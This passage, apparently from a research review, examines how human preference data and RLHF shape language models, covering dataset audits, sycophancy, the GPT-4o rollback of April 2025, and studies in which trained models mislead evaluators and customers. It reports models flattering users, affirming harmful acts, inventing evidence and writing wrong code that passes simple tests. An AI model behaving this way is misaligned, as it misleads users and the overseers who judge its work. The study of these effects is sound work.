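Other datasets share HH-RLHF's problem. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran an independent reward model over five open datasets that developers use for DPO. In four of them, it scored the chosen response higher in only 70 to 80 percent of pairs. Some of those choices came from GPT-4's ratings rather than from people, and the reward model can also be wrong. Agreement was higher in the fifth dataset, which contains only code, perhaps because a missing feature or a syntax error is easy to spot. Meta had similarly found that its safety reward model predicted clear choices far better than close ones.

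A single choice is weak evidence of what a rater values. Tendencies across thousands of choices are more informative, and a reward model learns these tendencies.

### What the conversations are about

In *Value Imprint* (2024), Obi, Pant and colleagues sorted 6,501 conversations from HH-RLHF by the main human value at stake. Practical information accounted for 37 percent and knowledge for its own sake for 31 percent. Justice and the rights of people and animals came last, at 3 percent. The team then trained a classifier to label the whole dataset, and it put 1.76 percent of the chosen conversations under justice and rights, the same share as for the rejected ones.

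Each label describes a conversation, and the chosen and rejected versions are mostly identical, so this match could occur even if the raters cared about justice. The classifier also processed at most 128 tokens, so in longer conversations it may not have reached the answers that differed. The audit is better evidence of what people ask about than of what raters value. As with InstructGPT, few of the comparisons raise a moral question directly, so a reward model has few examples of how raters weigh such questions.

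Some of the examples are also bad. One user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, and the chosen answer suggested redefining womanhood and calling women "Wombo". Raters comparing two answers can't mark both as unacceptable, so the rater may have picked this one because the other was worse. Developers have still used the dataset in more than 156 models, by Obi and colleagues' count.

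### Which qualities win

To find out what a reward model had learned from HH-RLHF, Revel and colleagues looked for the qualities that predict its scores. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text for 19 features. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the qualities that the dataset was meant to teach. The other 17, which the researchers call spoilers, included eloquence and a positive tone. They then fitted this equation:

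reward = baseline for the prompt + sum of the weights of the features present + error

A feature's weight is the number of points it adds to the reward when everything else stays the same. Training on HH-RLHF raised the weight of harmlessness from −0.85, a slight penalty, to 2.09, on a scale where scores ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. It lowered the weight of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The raters' choices had therefore taught the reward model mainly what Anthropic wanted, and had weakened a preference for eloquence that it already had from other data.

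A second test checked whether style could still mislead the reward model. Revel and colleagues had a small language model reword 1 percent of the pairs, then kept those whose marks for helpfulness and harmlessness stayed the same. The reward model's agreement with the raters dropped from 74 to 71 percent. Only tone had a statistically significant effect, so a more positive tone can slightly raise an answer's reward for reasons unrelated to its advice. When the rewording made the chosen answer less positive, or the rejected one more positive, the odds that the reward model would newly disagree with the rater rose by about an eighth.

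Movva and colleagues derived features from the data, whereas Revel and colleagues had to choose theirs in advance. Movva and colleagues converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding in each pair from the other. They used a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder to describe each difference with about 4 features from a set of 32, and a language model to name each feature from examples. They then estimated how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems.

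Some Community Alignment annotators had explained their choices in writing, and these explanations were used to check the method. About 60 percent of them matched at least one feature the method had found in the pair, compared with 33 percent when features were picked at random from the rest. The table shows some of the results, in percentage points.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in chance of winning |
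|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate content | −14 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 |
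| Community Alignment | Takes an optimistic view and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

The HH-RLHF crowdworkers tended to reject answers that went along with violent or illegal requests, but Chatbot Arena's visitors punished refusal more heavily than any other feature. Even some proper refusals of toxic requests lost to unsafe answers. This is less surprising given that the only person who votes on an answer is the one who typed the request, and that person usually wants it fulfilled.

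A fairly small number of these votes can make a reward model much worse at choosing safe answers. A reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on the Chatbot Arena data picked the safe answer in a safety test 8.9 percent of the time, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing. After they reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, it scored 46.2 percent, and its other scores stayed about the same.

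The raters' attitude to confidence is harder to interpret. In HH-RLHF, an answer that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question did 14 points worse, and one that gave advice directly instead of asking a clarifying question did 7 points better. The raters may only have wanted help where help was possible. But a reward model could learn from the same choices that doubt is always bad, and Movva and colleagues note earlier evidence that training on HH-RLHF makes models overconfident. In the case of the missed party, such a reward model might penalize an answer that first asks whether the friend had been counting on the user to come.

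PRISM's annotators disliked definite opinions on contested topics, but they disliked refusals to take any position even more. They seem to have wanted the model to engage with the question and give more than one side.

The table omits length because Movva and colleagues controlled for it, as the preference for longer answers is already well known. When they removed this control, features that mostly reflected length appeared among the preferences. OpenAI's contractors had also preferred longer summaries.

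The preferences recorded in different datasets also conflict. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Chatbot Arena and in a dataset drawn from Reddit, but less likely in HH-RLHF. Reddit users liked a critical stance that stressed harms, while Community Alignment's annotators disliked it. Developers often mix such datasets, and standard RLHF cannot represent the disagreement, so the trained model's behavior may be a compromise that suits neither group.

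Raters within one dataset also disagree. Community Alignment's annotators strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs on average, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent preferred paragraphs. A reward model fitted to the pooled choices learns the majority's preference. That hardly matters for bullet points, but the same thing happens when the minority differs about candor or religion.

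### Do raters reward agreement?

The most closely studied failing is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user when the assistant should correct or disagree with them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in five assistants of the time (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). For example, the assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and they often apologized for correct answers when the user questioned them. Since all five had been trained on human feedback, the team looked for the cause in the preference dataset HH-RLHF.

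They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of the dataset on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. They then predicted the raters' choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, writing the difference in reward as a weighted sum of the features:

r(A) − r(B) = sum of weight × feature difference

The feature difference is 1 if A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. The formula correctly predicted 71.3 percent of choices in pairs set aside for testing, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters did. The 23 features therefore capture most of what a much larger model could learn from the data.

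Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which response a rater chose, though an assertive tone was a better predictor in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favored truthful responses. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that going out with wet hair in cold weather causes a cold. Crowdworkers read a user's statement of a misconception and compared two answers, one that corrected it with an explanation and one that agreed persuasively. To make the agreeing answer appealing, the researchers picked the best of 4,096 attempts. The workers, who couldn't look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false.

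When the crowdworkers chose the agreeable answer, it was more likely because they couldn't tell it was false than because they liked flattery. They hadn't made the user's mistake themselves, so the answer didn't flatter them. Raters who know the subject would be fooled less often, but they might still enjoy hearing that they are right.

The preference model that Anthropic used for Claude 2 had a similar problem. It scored the persuasive falsehood higher than a bare correction 95 percent of the time, though it may partly have been rewarding detail, since the bare corrections contained no explanation. When the corrections did include an explanation, it still scored the falsehood higher for almost half of the hardest misconceptions. The model had learned from AI judgments as well as human ones, so not all of its errors can be attributed to human raters. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy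 in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, so imitation probably contributes too.

### When agreement is right

Bhattacharjee and colleagues object that agreeing with a user is often correct rather than sycophantic, as when the user claims that the earth is round. They therefore had a language model identify what the user claimed, judge whether the claim was valid, and rate each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table covers 41,783 graded instances from the three datasets. The gap is the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

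| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equal | Chosen answer less agreeable | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak and conclude that it undermines the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter. Their numbers are close to those of Sharma and colleagues, though the two conclusions sound opposed. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59 percent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 percent in Community Alignment. In the earlier study by Sharma and colleagues, the largest effect of any single feature would raise an answer's chance of being chosen from 50 to about 56 percent. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors in that study, but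 every feature had only a weak effect. Even a weak preference may be harmful, since strong optimization can turn a small advantage in the raters' choices into a large one in the model's answers.

The studies differ more in what they count as agreement. Sharma and colleagues' feature covers agreement with a user whether the user is right or wrong. Their formula also holds truthfulness constant, so the weight describes a choice between two equally truthful answers, one closer to the user's views. If the user is wrong, the agreeable answer is usually less truthful. Raters also reward truthfulness, so we can't tell from the weight for agreement alone which answer they would choose.

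Separating the claims by validity addresses this directly. These are the gaps for three of the groups that Bhattacharjee and colleagues report, in points:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

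HH-RLHF partly fits the reassuring interpretation, because its raters favored agreement with true factual claims much more than agreement with bad moral ones. Chatbot Arena doesn't fit it, because its voters favored agreement most when the user's moral claim was invalid. For example, a user who insists that her friend has no right to be upset about the party would tend to vote for an assistant that agrees with her.

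In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the chosen answer was slightly more likely than the rejected one to agree when it shouldn't have, by 2.3 and 2.0 points. It was also less likely to challenge a valid claim strongly, by 2.5 and 4.1 points. Some of raters' apparent preference for agreement is therefore a reasonable dislike of being wrongly corrected. But if most users in a dataset are right, raters who reward agreement for good reasons may still teach a reward model that agreement itself is good.

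These results depend on a language model's judgment of who was right, which is especially debatable for moral claims. When two other models graded the Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF pairs, they often disagreed with the main grader about which answer was more agreeable. The main grader found inappropriate agreement in 42 percent of answers, and the others in 31 and 32 percent. All three still found a positive overall gap in every dataset. Some groups are also small, since the researchers reported any with more than 100 comparisons, so a gap of −2.3 may not really differ from zero.

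### What the rating protocol changes

Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment differ by almost 26 points on invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the two protocols put people in different roles. Chatbot Arena voters may pick the answer they personally like, while Community Alignment annotators may judge with values in mind.

The effect of stakes gives this some support. On Chatbot Arena, the gap in favor of agreeable answers rose from 7.8 points when little depended on the user's claim to 16.3 points when a lot did. In HH-RLHF, it fell from 12.5 points to 2.9. People facing a real decision may want reassurance most when the decision is serious, while a worker playing a part is freer to prefer caution. This explanation is a guess, since the study didn't examine the raters' motives.

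The datasets differ in more than their protocols. Chatbot Arena has more users who seem hostile to disagreement, and the preference for agreeable answers is stronger in conversations with them. Community Alignment's four answers come from one model and are often equally agreeable, so its annotators have fewer chances to reward agreement. Because the study compared existing datasets, it couldn't isolate the effect of the protocol. That would require giving the same pairs of answers to similar raters under different instructions.

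Community Alignment's annotators also showed this problem. Among those in the United States, the gap was +10.1 points on false factual claims. It was −14.2 on contested claims that users made about themselves, where the annotators clearly favored the less agreeable answer. The same people can reward agreement with a user's factual mistake while also rewarding candor about the user's character.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative raters and checking, before training, whether raters' choices favor agreeing with the user when the user needs correcting. Developers could run this check on data they already have, much as Movva and colleagues corrected the votes against refusals.

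### Inferring the value behind a choice

Even when raters choose for good reasons, a model has to infer those reasons from their choices. Community Alignment's annotators were 34 points less likely to choose an answer that emphasized sustainability. Three quarters of them described their politics as center or left, so hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. The annotators were probably rejecting off-topic answers, but a reward model could learn to penalize an emphasis on sustainability even when it is relevant.

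Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested whether language models tend to infer moral values or superficial preferences from a user's choices. They invented users whose choices always combined a moral value with a superficial feature. For example, one user repeatedly picks AI tools that avoid harming people and adapt to how they are used, rather than tools that correct past errors and never change their behavior. These choices are equally consistent with caring about avoiding harm and with just liking adaptive software.

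The researchers then separated the value from the superficial feature it had been paired with. Given 5, 20 or 40 examples of a user's earlier choices, the model had to predict whether that user would pick a tool that avoids harm but never adapts, or one that adapts but puts correcting errors first. The values came from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. The superficial features included formal or informal forms of address. In a separate check, people could reliably tell the values from the superficial features.

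Across nine models, predictions followed the moral value only 30 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. All nine scored below chance, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to base their predictions on the underlying value raised their scores somewhat, but not to chance.

The models consistently leaned toward the superficial explanation, even though most people would consider avoiding harm more important. They weren't necessarily wrong about any particular user, since someone who picks adaptive software 40 times in a row may well like it.

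The test also involved no training. The models only read the choices in a prompt, so Ashkinaze and colleagues' result doesn't show what a reward model learns from 100,000 real comparisons. Those comparisons are more varied, and some will happen to separate a value from the style that usually goes with it. A developer can also collect such pairs deliberately, for example by having raters choose between a candid answer in clumsy prose and a flattering one in beautiful prose.

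## What happens when a model is optimized for raters' approval

Raters in the public datasets favor agreement only slightly. But in the example of the missed party, strong optimization turned a 55 percent preference for flattery over candor into a model that flattered in 79 percent of its answers. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when optimization strengthens such a preference, when it reverses it, and by how much.

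### How a slight tilt grows

Shapira and colleagues start from the formula for the optimized model, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward / β). (Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so in their paper a large β means strong optimization.) For any behavior, such as flattery, they prove that:

change in frequency = Cov(behavior, exp(reward / β)) / Z

The behavior counts as 1 if an answer shows it and 0 if it doesn't. Cov is the covariance over the starting model's answers. It is positive when answers that show the behavior tend to have larger values of exp(reward / β). Z is the average of exp(reward / β) over all the starting model's answers.

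In the party example with β at 1, the values are 1.22 for flattery, 1 for candor and 0.11 for cruelty, and their weighted average, Z, is 0.978. The covariance for flattery is 0.073. Dividing it by Z gives 0.075, so flattery rises by 7.5 percentage points, from 30 to 37.5 percent.

For a yes-or-no behavior, the covariance is the share of starting answers that show the behavior, times the share that don't, times the difference between the two groups' average values of exp(reward / β). In the example, that is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.349.

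Because the shift depends on the product of both shares, a model that is already certain barely shifts. Suppose only a candid and a flattering answer are possible. With β at 1, a model that starts out flattering half the time ends at 55 percent, but one that starts at 1 percent ends at about 1.2 percent. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that is confident of the facts, whatever the user believes, is close to immune. But this protection weakens as optimization gets stronger, which means a lower β. With β at 0.1, the second model would end at 7 percent, and at 0.01 it would flatter almost every time.

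Under weak optimization, sycophancy increases if answers that agree with a user's false claim score higher on average than answers that correct it. Under strong optimization, the average is a less reliable guide because the exponential gives far more weight to the few highest scores. For example, if every agreeing answer scores 1, nine in ten corrections score 0, and one in ten scores 5, agreement has the higher average and becomes more common when β is 10 (weak optimization). When β is 1 (strong optimization), the corrections that score 5 get so much weight that agreement becomes less common.

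The scores come from raters' choices. If those choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections exactly when the average log-odds of their beating a correction is positive. They can win most comparisons and still score lower. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60 percent of the time, while the tenth is so servile that it wins only 1 percent of the time. Agreement then wins 54 percent of comparisons, but the average log-odds is slightly negative, so weak optimization would reduce agreement. The modest advantage that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found for agreeable answers therefore isn't enough to predict what a model trained on the same choices will do.

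Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that training makes models more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, since that person may share any misconception in the prompt. Chatbot Arena users judge answers to their own prompts, and they favored agreement with invalid moral claims far more than other raters did. But the datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test the conjecture.

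### Choosing the best of several answers

A developer can also use a reward model without any further training, by sampling N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues prove a matching result for this best-of-N method:

change in frequency = N × Cov(behavior, U^(N−1))

U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given answer. It depends only on how the answers rank, so under this method a 55 percent preference for flattery does as much damage as a 95 percent preference. In the party example, if every flattering answer outscores every other answer, this method picks a flattering answer whenever at least one sample is flattering, which happens 76 percent of the time with four samples and 97 percent with ten.

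To test how often real reward models favor agreement, the team used factual questions to which a user had added a wrong guess, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise. A language model answered each question 128 times, agreeing with the guess in 64 answers and correcting it in the other 64. Three open reward models trained on human comparisons then scored the answers. The agreeing answers received a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts.

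As predicted, sycophancy under best-of-N sampling then rose with N on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and fell with N where corrections had scored higher. This result is partly built into the setup, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers, although the answers came from different models. A PPO-trained model was also more sycophantic than the SFT model it started from. The researchers acknowledge that the 30 to 40 percent figure has a weakness too, because the instructions that produced the agreeing answers may also have made them warmer or more assertive, and the reward models may have been scoring those qualities.

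As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising above its starting level:

penalty = β × log(average exp(reward / β) of agreeing answers / average for the rest)

If the result is negative, no penalty is needed. In the party example with β at 1, if flattery counts as the agreement to be penalized, the required penalty is 0.34. The model is then candid 69 percent of the time, flattering 30 percent and cruel 1 percent. Candor still replaces the cruelty after training, but the model flatters as often as it did after imitation, so a developer who wants less flattery than the writers produced would need a larger penalty.

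The method also needs a program that detects when an answer agrees with a false claim. Detection is hard when the agreement takes the form of a sympathetic tone or a selective account, and a model trained against a faulty detector may learn to exploit its errors. The team did not test the penalty, though it cites 2024 work in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

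### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. By Sunday, April 27, the company had noticed a problem. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, described the withdrawn model as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

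A second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that such feedback can favor agreeable answers, and that the update's changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

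OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The model did well on automatic tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, and the company followed the users' judgment. The user trial measured approval, so it could hardly show that the model had become too good at winning approval.

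The incident fits the theory but doesn't isolate the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI presented its diagnosis as an early assessment. The company also said that one reward had limited the sycophancy that another encouraged.

### Learning to persuade the judges

When raters can't easily tell whether an answer is right, optimization can reward whatever makes it look right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model of the same size wrote programs.

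The team trained both with PPO. For the reading task it used two reward models, one fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments and one fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. For programming it had too few human judgments to fit a reward model. Its evaluators checked programs by trying a couple of simple tests, so the team imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

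People then judged 250 outputs from each model, without knowing which model produced them. The 35 readers had three minutes per answer and the 10 programmers had ten minutes per program, and both groups earned more for judging correctly. The last column covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
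|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The reading model had invented evidence before RLHF too, but now people found it convincing, as with its authoritative-sounding statistics. Its arguments for wrong answers also no longer contradicted themselves. The coding model's programs were too tangled to read easily, so the evaluators had to rely on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them.

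The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness does not explain their mistakes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so reinforcement learning itself was not the problem either. The problem was the gap between what was right and what the reward could detect. Moral advice has such a gap too, and there is no set of correct answers to measure it with.

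### Indifference to truth

A model can also stop reporting what it has the information to know. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, borrow a distinction from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A liar cares about the truth enough to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. The team measures this indifference as follows:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between the model's belief and its claim|

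The belief is the probability the model gives to a statement in a multiple-choice question, and the claim is what it tells the user. The index is near 0 when claims follow beliefs, and also when claims consistently contradict beliefs, as a perfect liar's would. It is near 1 when claims and beliefs are unrelated.

The main test was set in an online shop. The model could see the products' features. The customer could see only their prices and asked about one feature, such as whether a television had 8K resolution. The table gives the share of cases in which Llama 3 8B told the customer that the cheapest product had the desired feature.

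| What the model's information said | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. The model's beliefs stayed much closer to the facts than its claims did, so RLHF had mainly weakened the link between what the model believed and what it said. Paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, also became more common and nearly twice as harmful to customers. On a broader set of advice scenarios, the various kinds of misleading language increased by only about 8 to 10 percent, compared with 27 to 58 percent in the shop scenario.

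The RLHF models came from an earlier study by the same group, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which Llama 3.1 70B took the place of human raters, playing the customer and choosing between pairs of conversations. The results show what happens when a judge rewards immediate satisfaction, but not how often people would have made the same choices.

The earlier study also tried a remedy, in which the simulated customer learned how the purchase had turned out before stating its preference. Both versions of the model were trained with preference optimization and differed only in what the customer knew when judging. The team then had 200 people shop with one model or the other. Right after the conversation, they rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for ordinary RLHF and 3.69 for the version trained with hindsight. Once they knew what they had bought, they rated ordinary RLHF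 2.65 and the hindsight version 3.71, and 64 percent of those who had used ordinary RLHF regretted their decision, compared with 23 percent for the hindsight version.

In the missed party example, the equivalent would be to tell the rater whether the friendship survived before they judge the advice. But people can still disagree about whether repairing the friendship was worth an undeserved apology, whereas whether a television has 8K resolution is a matter of fact.

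### Advice about other people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often eleven finished assistants affirmed what the user had done in dilemmas much like the one about the party. The assistants included GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek.

Across all the data, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, a figure apparently in percentage points, since one of the human baselines was zero. That baseline came from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers kept only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human figure is zero because of this selection, and individual commenters may well have been kinder than the verdict. The models still affirmed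 the poster in 51 percent of these cases. Among 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as lying about having sent documents or forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47 percent of the time.

The affirmation is often indirect. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) quotes a reply to a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The reply called his actions "unconventional" and credited him with a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

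Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma and read either an affirming or a critical reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an affirming or a critical chatbot. Those who talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to make amends than those who talked to the critical one. The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas. In letters to the other person, 75 percent of those who received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who received affirmation.

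Participants nevertheless rated the affirming replies higher in quality, trusted the model more and were 13 percent more likely to say they would return to it. A company that trained a model on ratings like these would be rewarding advice that left people less willing to apologize. But the experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, so criticism may account for some of the difference.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) found a similar harm in a task that didn't involve anyone's conduct. They asked 557 people to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, with a chatbot supplying further examples. The rule was that all the numbers were even. With GPT-5.1's default behavior, 5.9 percent found the rule, compared with 29.5 percent of those who saw random examples of it. A person who guesses "increases by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 becomes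 more confident without learning anything. The chatbot can mislead people in this way without praising them or saying anything false.

Both studies tested finished models, which had learned from web text, demonstrations, comparisons and other rewards. The studies can show that assistants are sycophantic and that this affects people, but not which of these training sources caused the sycophancy.

### Where in training sycophancy appears

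Some developers of open models release a copy after each training stage, which lets researchers measure how much sycophancy each stage adds. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared these copies for three model families, SmolLM3, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) generally added the most sycophancy. On one measure for OLMo 3, SFT added 8.0 points and direct preference optimization (DPO) added 2.2. The largest increase, 11.7 points, came from a last stage of reinforcement learning that used a program to check answers and did not use anyone's preferences.

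*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reached a different result for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. It measured how often the model abandoned its answer to a factual question when the user objected. That rate more than doubled during DPO and stayed high afterward.

The choice of test probably explains some of the conflict. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may change its answer because the user's claim strongly influenced it or because it never held the answer firmly, and that later training mostly changes how firmly it holds its answers. Even base models behave differently across tests. They readily gave in to users' mistakes in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, but *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites measurements in which they seldom gave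 up a correct answer just because someone challenged it.

Even when DPO makes a model sycophantic, human raters may not be the cause. Language models produced the comparisons for OLMo 3. A GPT model judged some of them, while others paired answers from two models and marked one model's answers as chosen. How sycophantic the trained model became depended on how sycophantic the chosen model was relative to the rejected one, even though the training data looked neutral. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) could not find the source of the sycophancy in the data, and removing 30,000 suspect pairs reduced it only slightly.

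Shapira and colleagues' formula describes one way a model can become sycophantic, and the experiments confirm that this happens. They don't show that it accounts for most of the sycophancy in today's assistants. A model can also learn sycophancy by imitating demonstrations that open by validating the user.

### What optimization removes

The covariance formula applies equally to behavior that raters dislike. In the party example, even mild optimization nearly eliminated the cruelty that imitation preserved.

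Several results support this defense of preference optimization. Best-of-N sampling made answers less sycophantic on the 60 to 70 percent of prompts where corrections scored higher. Wen and colleagues got more accurate models by rewarding accuracy. According to OpenAI, a reward signal had been limiting GPT-4o's sycophancy before the April update.

The argument that optimizing for raters' approval reduces cruelty and abuse is stronger than the evidence for it. HH-RLHF's raters tended to reject answers that went along with violent requests, which gives optimization a signal against such answers. But InstructGPT, whose labelers prioritized helpfulness to the user, was about as toxic as GPT-3 by default. Optimization removes abuse only if raters penalize it in the situations where it occurs.

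### Are prohibitions easier to teach?

If training removes clear wrongs more reliably than it instills good judgment, perhaps developers should ask people mainly what they reject. Quan Cheng (2026) argues for this in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, a position paper without new experiments. Which of two answers is better depends on the user, the purpose, the tone and much else. A comparison reduces all of this to a single choice, and the model learns to agree with the user from such choices because agreement correlates with seeming good. A prohibition, such as one against inventing a citation, is independent of the others and easy to check. Each new prohibition rules out more answers without readmitting any, so with enough of them almost any remaining answer should be acceptable.

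Cheng cites studies in which negative feedback alone was enough. In one, penalizing wrong solutions to math problems without rewarding right ones worked as well as PPO. He also says that Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model criticize and revise its answers according to written principles, made Claude less sycophantic than competing models.

The math result is real evidence, but it comes from a subject in which a program can recognize every error. Claude is weaker evidence because Constitutional AI doesn't rely on prohibitions alone. It also trains a reward model on an AI's judgments. Sharma and colleagues also found that Claude, like other assistants, was sycophantic.

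The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues comes close to a direct test. Its reward was based on a short list of separate, checkable requirements, in this case two tests that a program had to pass. Optimization produced wrong programs that passed both. More tests would have caught more errors, but someone has to think of them, and the evaluators' own tests also let wrong programs through. The evaluators had to say whether an answer was correct, rather than which answer they liked. Cheng recommends this kind of question, but RLHF still made the evaluators worse at answering it.

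People also reject good responses. Chatbot Arena users voted against even proper refusals, so a model trained on their votes would learn to comply with requests it should refuse. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but a user can also give one because they dislike a true answer.

Moral prohibitions can conflict too. For example, a model advising a dull novelist's friend must neither deceive nor hurt the novelist, but it can obey both rules by saying nothing useful. Cheng accepts that helpfulness and tone need positive preferences, and would use prohibitions only for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency.

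Within those limits, the proposal fits Meta's finding that raters' safety choices are far more predictable when one answer is clearly better. Cruelty is easier to train away than flattery because nearly all raters recognize and reject it, and an ordinary comparison can record that rejection as well as a prohibition can. A rule against flattery would still depend on judges who notice when they are being flattered, and in experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, participants rated the affirming and the critical AI as equally objective.

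## When models write the demonstrations and judge the comparisons

Language models now write many of the demonstrations and judge many of the comparisons. A demonstration may therefore show how another model answers, and a comparison may show how a model interpreted written instructions, such as a rule against flattery.

### How models took over the two jobs

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, used models both to write demonstrations and to judge comparisons. *Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues, 2026) describes its two steps. First, a model revises answers to fit a constitution, in this case a list of principles, and the revised answers become the demonstrations for SFT. Then a reward model learns from a model's choices between pairs of answers. In the original version, models judged which answers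 were less harmful, while people judged which were more helpful.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is the general name for the second half of this method. In a 2023 study that Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues cite, RLAIF performed about as well as RLHF on summaries and helpful conversation. A shorter version leaves out the reward model and has a language model score each answer during training, often using a rubric, a written list of what to reward and penalize.

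Developers also train models on answers written by other models, which is called distillation. According to Google DeepMind, the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 wrote the demonstration answers for OLMo 3. Models also produced its comparisons, so people had little direct part in either.

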